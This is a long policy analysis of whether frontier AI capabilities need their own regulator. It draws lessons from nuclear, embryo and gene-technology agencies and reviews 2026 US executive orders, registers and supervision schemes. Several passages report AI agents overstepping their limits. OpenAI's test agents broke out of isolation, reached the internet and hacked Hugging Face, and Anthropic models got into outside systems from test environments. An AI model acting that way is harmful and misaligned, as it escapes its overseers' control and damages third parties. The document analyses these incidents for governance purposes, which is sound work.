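The argument against combining promotion and regulation applies well to AI because it concerns officials' incentives rather than reactor physics. The licensing model applies less well. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and inspectors can visit it, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Even the 18-month limit, which is fast by nuclear standards, would be longer than the commercial life of many models.

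### Britain's embryo authority

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978. No existing regulator was obviously responsible for embryos in a laboratory, and the public disagreed about whether embryo research should happen at all. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Her committee's 1984 report recommended a new licensing authority, independent of government, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

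Parliament took six more years to act. In 1985 a bill to outlaw embryo research won a large majority in an early vote but ran out of time before it could pass. Worried scientists and doctors set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority that year, which inspected clinics and approved research projects but had no legal power to stop them. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the authority it created began licensing in August 1991, thirteen years after Louise Brown's birth.

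The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) got much stronger powers than its voluntary predecessor. Creating an embryo outside the body without its licence is a crime. Parliament put the 14-day limit in the Act itself, so the HFEA can't relax it under pressure from researchers. The chair, the deputy chair and more than half of the members must come from outside medicine and embryo research, so doctors and scientists can advise and vote but can't outvote everyone else. This is a more direct defence against regulatory capture than most agencies have.

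The HFEA was a specialist regulator with a strong statute, yet it nearly lost authority over human cloning, the most controversial new development in its field. Like the American rules on plant pests, the Act depended on a description of the technique, and the technique changed. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by placing the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that a human embryo made this way fell outside the Act, so the HFEA had no power over it. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency ban on implanting cloned embryos. Higher courts reversed the ruling, and the House of Lords settled the matter in the HFEA's favour in 2003.

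The HFEA also lacks power over some ordinary problems. Many clinics sell patients extra treatments that have little evidence behind them. The HFEA can publish ratings of that evidence, but it can't control prices or fine clinics. Its main sanctions affect a clinic's licence, and closing a clinic while patients are in treatment is too drastic for most offences.

British governments have twice tried to get rid of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. In the mid-2000s, the Labour government planned to merge it with the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and tissue, but gave up in 2007. The coalition government elected in 2010 promised to cut the number of public bodies and listed both authorities among those to cut. In 2012 it consulted on three options. The Department of Health preferred to abolish both and give most of their work to the Care Quality Commission,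 a general inspector of health and care services.

Three-quarters of those who replied opposed the plan, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. The government backed down in January 2013 (Laurance, 2013, *Fertility regulator wins reprieve*), but then asked whether the two authorities should merge with each other. Justin McCracken, who led the review of this question, found little overlap between them, and the Department of Health announced that they would stay separate. His report still made 18 recommendations for greater efficiency, transparency and accountability.

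This is decent evidence that a narrow specialist body can win the confidence of the people who deal with it. It is weaker evidence that the body works better than a general inspector would have, because nobody tried the alternative and most people who answer such consultations have an interest in keeping their regulator. The attempts did harm even though they failed. The Progress Educational Trust complained of two years of uncertainty affecting the HFEA's work, and a small AI body that depends on scarce engineers could lose many of them over a similar period.

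AI regulators could most usefully copy the board's membership. How much risk from a new model the public should accept isn't a purely technical question, and a board on which developers and engineers can't outvote everyone else would have a better claim to answer it. The 14-day rule is harder to copy because it depends on an embryo's age, which anyone can work out by counting days, whereas testers may miss some of a model's abilities.

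### Comparing the four

The staff numbers in the table are approximate and refer to recent years.

| | Time to set up | Staff | Main power | Independence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biotechnology framework | Two years, with no new law | None of its own | Each agency's existing powers | Depends on each agency | Eight years of moving the mosquito between agencies; a coordinating committee that collapsed |
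| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 100 days after the law, following a decade of criticism | Nearly 3,000 | Licenses reactors and can shut them down | High on paper, weaker since 2025 | Leniency at Davis-Besse; slow and costly reviews |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | Nine months after the law, seven years after the Warnock report | Under 100 | Licenses clinics and research, backed by criminal law | Majority from outside the field | Near loss of cloned embryos; no power to fine |
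| Gene Technology Regulator | Six months after the law | About 50 | Licenses living organisms | Independent official inside a health department | States blocked crops it had licensed, for trade reasons outside its remit |

In these cases, nearly all the delay came before the law passed. Once legislators had agreed, the new bodies opened within nine months, which weakens the objection, often made by opponents of a new AI agency, that it would take too long. All three bodies built on earlier arrangements. The NRC inherited its staff, and the other two took over from voluntary schemes. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2001) let organisations that already operated under the voluntary system receive their certificates on the day the new one started. A country that already has an AI testing institute could probably move at a similar speed if its legislature agreed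 on a bill.

An agency's staff size seems to depend on how broad its job is. Australia's office has about 50 people because the food and medicines agencies handle the rest of the work. The NRC needs many times more because it writes the rules, reviews designs and keeps inspectors at every operating plant. A frontier AI body that tested models and passed its findings on would look more like the Australian office, although its engineers would cost far more.

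These four cases aren't a random sample. Three are well-known agencies that survived, and people write histories of agencies that survive. Comparisons like this usually omit short-lived bodies such as the American biotechnology committee, which lasted about four years, so they overstate how long new bodies last.

Looking only at famous agencies also hides the successes of existing regulators. The FDA has limited radiation leakage from microwave ovens since the early 1970s through an office it already had, but few people have heard of this work and it is rarely cited as a regulatory success. Such cases may be common, and if they are, a list of famous agencies will make creating a new body look more necessary than it was. A fairer test would follow every technology that prompted calls for a new regulator in a given period, such as the 1970s, including those where the government did nothing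 and nothing went wrong.

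## Should frontier capabilities have a regulator of their own?

Earlier technologies offer some guidance on how to build a frontier AI body, but whether to build one depends mostly on the models themselves and on what the body would do. Some people want it to find out what the most capable models can do, some want it to coordinate existing agencies, and others want it to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. People often use an argument for one of these powers as if it supported all three.

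In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work* (The Hill, 2023), Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new regulator but wanted Congress to charter an "AI Center of Competence" that would advise agencies without regulating anyone. The economist Anton Korinek favoured an agency with enforcement powers that would oversee general-purpose AI and share its technical knowledge with sector regulators, as MacCarthy reported in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (2023). In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a campaign group that regards AI as an extinction risk, calls for an independent commission that would license frontier models and could shut down dangerous ones.

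### Dangers that arise before release

Sector regulators mostly deal with products already on sale or in use, but a frontier model can do damage before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, according to Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). No bank, hospital or carmaker was using the model, so no sector regulator had a reason to examine it.

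Montgomery, by contrast, wrote that rules should apply to particular uses of AI, because its risk to society occurs "at the point where it touches people". That fits most of the harms AI has caused so far. For example, a biased hiring tool harms nobody until an employer uses it. The AI Now Institute similarly objects to rules based on a model's size, because the model's risks depend closely on where people deploy it.

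The July break-in is a counterexample, and Hadfield (2026) replies more generally in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the appliances that run on it, which gives appliance makers a safe and stable supply to build on. The comparison is limited because engineers know what a safe voltage is, while nobody can yet predict everything a model will be able to do from its training. The comparison is therefore a better argument for inspecting models than for setting a standard they must meet.

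### Scarce testers and hidden models

Proper testing of a frontier model requires access inside the company that makes it. Outsiders can test most other technologies without the maker's help. A safety researcher can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and patents describe how many inventions work. Hadfield points out that outsiders can't study frontier models this way, because developers keep their methods secret and universities can't afford to build copies. A tester can send questions to a chatbot, but can't tell from the answers how often real users ask such things, which model answered or whether the company has changed it since the last test.

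Regulating frontier capabilities also requires expertise, and most of the people who have it work for the developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls such talent the scarcest resource for a frontier body. A shared team would need fewer of these experts than separate teams at each agency, as it would for Britain's regulators. It would also need only five agreements to get access from five developers, while ten agencies negotiating separately would need 50.

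Montgomery objects that a new agency would lack the sector knowledge that existing ones have. The Federal Railroad Administration understands railways, and an AI agency would not. She also expects a new agency to take years to create. Her point about railways is right for deciding whether to let AI software control a train's brakes, but it matters much less for determining whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious, since the answer doesn't depend on which industry buys the model.

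A 2023 commentary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, opposes any AI agency but accepts that there is "a common core of technical knowledge". It argues that centralizing the policy expertise needed to judge particular uses would bring little or no benefit. Korinek held a similar view of the skills involved but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted an agency with extraordinary skill in machine learning, which would not necessarily need expertise in particular businesses.

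With earlier technologies, most of the delay came before legislators passed a law, and Britain's AI Security Institute hired more than 100 technical staff within about two years. A shortage of testers is only a reason to share them, which Montgomery's advisory centre would also do, so someone can accept the whole argument and still oppose a regulator. The weakness of such a centre is that companies could refuse it access, so even a body that only gathers information may need a legal right to obtain it.

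### Findings that are dangerous to share

Some test results could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. But a similar attack on full AES would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and a regulator that received it would need secure computers and staff with security clearance.

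Giving every sector regulator those facilities would be expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser of the US standards institute, predicts that a frontier testing body will soon produce findings of this kind. It also warns that a single body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Testers could reduce that risk by working on the companies' premises, so that there is no second copy of a model to steal, but their reports would still be sensitive.

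A government could have an intelligence agency regulate frontier capabilities, since it already knows how to keep secrets. ControlAI leaves open several other places to house the regulator but advises against this one because US law restricts how defence and intelligence agencies may deal with American companies. Foreign governments and the public would probably also find such an agency harder to trust.

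Secrecy makes coordination harder. A hospital regulator can't warn hospitals about a finding it can't see, so the testing body would need a version of the finding it could safely share. A warning such as "Stop using this model for remote access until Friday" might be enough for a hospital, without any description of the attack.

### Risks without an owner, and a regulator of everything

Cryptography also shows why some risks have no natural regulator. Banks, hospitals and phone companies all depend on the same ciphers, and each of their regulators could reasonably expect somebody else to check the mathematics. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made a broader version of this argument in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He accepted that existing agencies would handle AI in their own sectors, but thought their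 separate decisions would not produce a coherent national policy. His proposed agency would identify a risk, ask industry experts to help write a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough and punish companies that broke it.

Wheeler had consumer-facing digital services in mind, including search engines and online shops, and the Federalist Society commentary attacks this breadth. AI has uses in every industry, so an agency responsible for all of them would be an "economy-wide regulator" that took over work from Congress and dozens of agencies. The risks of AI in policing have very little in common with those of AI in music. This seems close to a decisive objection to one agency for all AI.

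MacCarthy wants a new digital regulator for social media, search, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology, but he argues that it should not regulate general-purpose AI as such. Like any other sector regulator, it would deal with AI when those companies use it, for example to set prices or target advertisements. He leaves open whether some other agency should regulate general-purpose AI.

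The usual reply to the Federalist Society objection is to give the frontier body a narrow mandate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would have it cover specific companies, selected by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, so the body would regulate a small group of companies rather than the whole economy.

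They prefer this to a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because such a threshold can miss capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used less training compute than the 10²⁶ operations that a proposed California law had set as its threshold. Compute is also hard to count. Developers train models on text that other models have written, and a law would have to settle whether the compute behind that text counts and how to treat training runs that fail and start again.

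A rule about companies also has the advantage of covering practices as well as models, such as how a developer guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. But a small firm that found a cheap way to match the leaders could stay below a spending threshold, just as o1-mini stayed below a compute threshold.

AI Now also sees a boundary problem, since a law covering every company that builds AI for its own use would make Walmart an AI company. A high spending threshold would exclude most such firms, but the narrower the mandate, the fewer risks the new body can take on that no existing agency is responsible for. For example, if AI agents from twenty small companies interact badly in a financial market, a regulator of the ten largest developers may have no power over any of the twenty. A narrow mandate answers the Federalist Society's objection partly by giving up some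 of what Wheeler wanted.

### What each argument supports

| Argument for a separate body | To know | To coordinate | To forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can do damage before release | Strong support, since sector regulators see them too late | Little support | Some support, if testers can identify the dangerous models |
| Testers are scarce, and one team costs less | Strong support, though a shared pool could be enough | Some support, since agencies need the results | None |
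| Findings may have to stay secret | Strong support | Weighs against wide sharing | None |
| Some risks belong to no sector | Some support | Strong support | Some support, if no existing agency can act against the developer |

The case for a body that gathers knowledge about frontier capabilities is therefore much stronger than the case for one that can ban them. A ban also depends more heavily on the quality of the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article finds no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the top score on a test, so the test no longer distinguishes between them, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate can also go out of date when the developer updates the model.

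Even a fairly good test could be a poor basis for a ban. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so only about one in seven flagged models would be dangerous. That is a good reason to examine all 114 more closely, but banning them all would block 98 harmless models.

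Whether the ban would still be worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong decision delays a useful model by a month and a missed danger kills thousands of people, a government might sensibly accept six delays for each danger it stops. ControlAI would put the burden of proof on developers, who could not build or release a system without a robust case that it was safe. Weak tests would then be a reason to hold models back, though people who think regulators should have to prove danger would see them as a reason to let models through. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but people would still differ about who should bear the risk in the meantime.

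ControlAI's plan also shows how a power to forbid tends to expand. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU only presumes systemic risk. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre at that limit would need over three years of continuous running to reach the training threshold, so the rule would cover facilities that pose little danger by themselves.

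Under the same plan, anyone building an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic for applications similar to existing ones, but the regulator would still receive forms from every industry that uses AI. The rule has a sound purpose, since a company could otherwise get a dangerous general model approved by describing one harmless use, but it would recreate the economy-wide regulator that a narrow mandate is supposed to avoid. The plan would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that leading developers were already trying to make them do this in 2025.

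### Continuous supervision of a few companies

Governments have options between watching and banning. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision, which gives officials wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors work this way. They read internal documents, question employees at every level and can demand changes when something worries them, without having to show that the bank broke a detailed rule.

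For AI, a law would prohibit some activity, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would send regular reports on its work, safeguards and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence, all without waiting for a new statute.

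Supervision suits a technology that changes between inspections. An inspector who examined only finished products would have missed the model behind the July break-in, because the model existed only inside OpenAI. A supervisor who attended the company's safety meetings might at least have asked how the test agents were isolated from one another.

A regulator for frontier capabilities would be affordable because there are few developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, overseeing five to ten AI developers would require 75 to 200 people. That is more than Australia's gene technology office employs, but a small fraction of the US nuclear regulator's staff. AI specialists would, however, cost more than most bank examiners.

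*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer paper, sets a demanding test for using supervision. No other form of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision can achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets this test. His conditions for success are technical expertise, a clearly defined scope and good information security. The scope may be the hardest to maintain, because legislators who have just created an expert AI body will be tempted to make it responsible for bias, privacy and copyright as well.

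The comparison with banking also makes AI supervision look somewhat more promising than it should. Bank supervisors have agreed-upon ways to measure many of the risks they look for, while AI supervisors would have to develop theirs as they worked. Before the 2008 financial crisis, even supervisors who knew individual banks well missed how trouble at one would spread to others.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, suggests keeping two of these jobs apart. The AI Security Institute would remain a source of expertise inside government and would advise a separate regulator of frontier companies. The worry is that companies would cooperate less with testers who could punish them. This is a serious concern where testers' access depends on goodwill, but less so under Wills's scheme, because a developer that refused to cooperate could not legally train its next model.

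The US centre for testing frontier models is already part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can't punish anyone. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that the institute develops consensus standards and is not a regulator. She wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside the companies right away, and to give a commission six months to produce a first report on the wider federal role. That order makes sense if there is a stronger case for finding out what the companies are doing than for prohibiting any of it, since the reviewers' findings could inform the decision about further powers.

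### Who would the regulator serve?

Regulatory capture is probably the best argument against a specialised body. According to the Federalist Society commentary, the risk is highest for agencies that write rules for a single industry, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption. Large AI companies could help write rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Close supervision adds to the risk because officials would spend years working with the same few companies, any of which could offer them a much higher salary.

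ControlAI suggests funding the regulator through fees on the companies it regulates, and cites the Food and Drug Administration's "proven approach". AI Now cites the same agency as a warning. By one 2022 estimate, company fees pay for 65% of the agency's work. Every five years it negotiates with the industry over how to spend the money, and it reports back on whether it has met its deadlines. A frontier regulator funded this way could end up promising faster reviews to the companies it was meant to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes letting industry pay for shared testing equipment, but using only neutral funding for the work of deciding what counts as "safe".

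To guard against regulatory capture, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs, panels that represent different interests, and technical staff inside the regulator so that it doesn't depend on the companies' explanations. Financial regulators also move supervisors between firms and examine the same question at several firms at once, which makes an unusually lenient supervisor easier to spot. The drawback of rotation is that a supervisor who has just learned how one developer works must start again at another.

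Governments can capture a regulator as well. ControlAI's commission would have members from both parties serving staggered terms, but that design protects an agency much less now that the president can dismiss its members at will. The Supreme Court upheld that power in June 2026, overturning a precedent from 1935, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes limiting what the state may use companies' reports for and setting an expiry date for the powers.

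Existing agencies face all these pressures too, so the risk of capture isn't enough to decide whether to create a new one. But it is a reason to be careful about which powers the new body gets. A captured licensing agency can keep competitors out of the market altogether, while a captured tester may write a lenient report, which another laboratory could challenge if it had access to the model.

### Starting with a register

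Hadfield would begin with the modest task of registering models. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Developers would disclose each model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the tests they had run and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the information confidential. The three set the starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that level, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

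Business customers would help enforce the rule. A company buying access to a model would have to check its registration or risk a penalty, just as an employer must check that a new worker has the right to work. The rule would therefore also reach foreign developers who wanted American customers. The register's staff would learn how the technology was developing, and Hadfield hopes they would become the "seed crystal" for any later agency that the evidence justified.

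The scheme would do more than gather information. If the government suspended a model's registration, business customers would have to stop using it, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Someone would have to decide when to use the switch and on what evidence, and the tests that could supply that evidence are still immature. A government that wanted only information could leave the switch out of the law at first, but it would then have to pass another law during an emergency to add it.

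New York is about to try registration, with one office collecting information from developers and another enforcing the law. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, so even a small office took almost six months to begin full-time staffing. Large frontier developers must register with it by January 1, 2027, and then send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the state attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law.

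The register of deployed models that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed would not have included the unreleased model behind the July break-in. Requiring registration at the start of training would cover such models, but developers would have to describe a model before they knew what it could do. They would then have to update the entry as they tested the model, and the register would need staff who could tell when an update was worrying.

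## How has the US executive branch divided the work?

A New York state law created an office for frontier developers, but no federal agency has a dedicated legal mandate for frontier models, so presidents have divided the work by executive order. An executive order, which is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, can direct agencies to use powers and money that Congress has already provided. It can't give them new powers or money, and the next president can cancel it.

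### The 2023 order

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Order 14110, October 2023) spread AI tasks across much of the government. The Department of Energy worked on tests for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, Homeland Security on risks to critical infrastructure, and the health department on AI in medicine. A new White House council coordinated them. Biden only encouraged independent regulators to use their powers over AI, because presidents did not then give these regulators direct orders.

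The Department of Commerce was to oversee frontier models by requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of its safety tests. The department would use a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence. The reporting requirement resembled the register that Hadfield and her colleagues had proposed a few months earlier, but it also covered models still in training.

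President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. A new governor of New York could not abolish that state's register in the same way, because a statute establishes it.

### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his own order on frontier models on June 2, 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a general-purpose model could hack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. The order gives no tasks to the agencies responsible for medicines, vehicles and consumer credit.

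| Task | Who leads | Who else takes part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend national security computer systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Nobody named | July 2 |
| Defend the military's own systems | Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) | Nobody named | July 2 |
| Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
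| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA), CISA | July 2 |
| Look for grant money for detecting flaws with AI | White House budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| Build a classified benchmark and a voluntary review of new models | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | August 1 |
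| Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | August 1 |
| Prosecute AI-assisted hacking | Attorney General | Nobody named | No deadline |

AI can now find flaws in software faster than the owners can repair them, and several organisations may scan the same program while other programs go unscanned. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, check that reported flaws are real and decide which repairs come first. The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge. The Treasury may have been chosen because it already looks after cybersecurity in the financial sector, and because financial authorities in Britain and Japan were among those that responded to Mythos Preview in the spring.

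The instruction to prosecutors covers the fourth case in the earlier example, in which a criminal uses a model to break into a company. It creates no new crime, but prosecutors are to prioritize existing laws against computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud, including when someone uses AI agents to get data. These laws are poorly suited to agents that break in without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's did the following month, because the main hacking statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

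None of this work received new funding. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also noted that the order leaves unclear which organisation should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.

### How a voluntary review works

A developer finishing a model that seems unusually good at hacking may ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The government then runs its classified benchmark on the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can then use the model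 to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

Every step is optional for the developer. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered access for only a few hours would still comply with the order. The period also ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum interval between that release and a public one. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

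The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military systems, decides what counts as covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director doesn't have to consult the Treasury, even though it is one of the three leaders of the whole process, or NIST, which houses the government's centre for testing frontier models.

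The NSA is a good candidate to assess these models because it knows what a capable attacker can do and already has the cleared staff and secure computers that dangerous findings require. But it also breaks into foreign systems and may want the same abilities it is assessing. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum that directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. The NSA is therefore a likely customer for the models it assesses, which is a milder form of the conflict inside the old Atomic Energy Commission. For now the conflict matters less than it did there, because a designation doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

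Joint leadership may be a bigger problem. The order puts the same three agencies in charge of both parts of the voluntary framework, though the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks names the NSA first for one part and the Treasury first for the other. Each agency can claim the work if it brings money and influence, and blame the other two if a review goes wrong. Theories of shared authority predict both kinds of behaviour, and the order could easily have named one leader instead.

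### A framework that outsiders can't read

A White House official confirmed on August 3, two days after the deadline, that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish it and would share it only with a select group of companies.

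The June order lists what the framework has to allow: a way to ask whether a model is covered, access of up to 30 days, and a joint choice of partners. The public doesn't know where the threshold lies, how long the reviews usually last, or what happens when officials find something alarming and the developer wants to go ahead.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its benchmark, developers could train models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which skills the testers overlook. These risks are a good reason to hide the test questions but a weaker reason to hide the procedure. US bank supervisors publish their examiners' manuals and keep each bank's results confidential, and a similar arrangement would probably work here.

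The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Because the framework is secret, hardly anyone outside the government and the companies can check for any of these problems.

### The case for asking nicely

The administration's first argument for voluntary cooperation is about competition. According to the June order, the United States leads in AI because its industry is talented and the government refuses to burden it with heavy regulation. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with starting "a new era of innovation" by removing Biden's AI policies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’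 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The effect of light regulation on the American lead is hard to test, since the country also has most of the capital and a large share of the chips. Speed is a more practical argument for the policy. The agencies finished the framework in about two months, and a binding rule would have taken far longer, even if an agency had the legal authority to write one. Companies may also be more open with officials who can't fine them.

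There is some evidence that companies will cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing before release, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). No law required these agreements. But a company gives up little by agreeing to a test as long as the test can't delay a profitable model, so the agreements are weak evidence of what would happen after a bad result.

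### The letter to Anthropic

The government took a much harder line on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June order. Anthropic received a Department of Commerce letter requiring it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released only days before. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which cited national security authorities.

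Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night. It had little choice, since an AI service doesn't normally know its users' nationality. Amazon's cloud business, which also sold access to the models, said Anthropic had asked it to turn them off for all users in all regions. Older Claude models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter an escalation and advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

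The government acted under export control law, which lets it restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such a letter can apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The government did not publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed only that Commerce sent the letter.

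Anthropic called the episode a "misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access. In a statement carried by the British radio station LBC, it also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company announced successors to both models in November, so the order did not keep its best models off the market permanently.

The letter did not formally contradict Trump's June order. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit, but another clause leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged. Commerce already had export controls, so it could use a letter to do to one company much of what Trump had declined to set up for the industry.

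But export controls are an odd tool for a dangerous model, because they restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Mythos 5 while a Canadian security engineer at Anthropic lost access. California could limit its order against Waymo to freeways because the company needed a state permit. Commerce had no similar permit requirement for AI models, so it used export controls.

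This is roughly what to expect when no agency has the job. Officials will usually find a power that covers the problem, but it will have the limits and side effects of the purpose Congress designed it for. It may also belong to an unexpected agency. In May, Commerce was running the testing agreements. Under the June 2 order it was one of several departments to consult, and on June 12 it shut the models down.

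The episode could make developers more or less willing to submit models for voluntary review. A developer may hesitate to show officials a powerful model early if doing so might lead to another letter. Or it may decide that officials will find out anyway, and that it is safer to involve them before launch. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply. Anthropic said afterwards, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

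### The September accord

The administration went back to voluntary promises in September, after a summer of AI incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

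The accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models don't break into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
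- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

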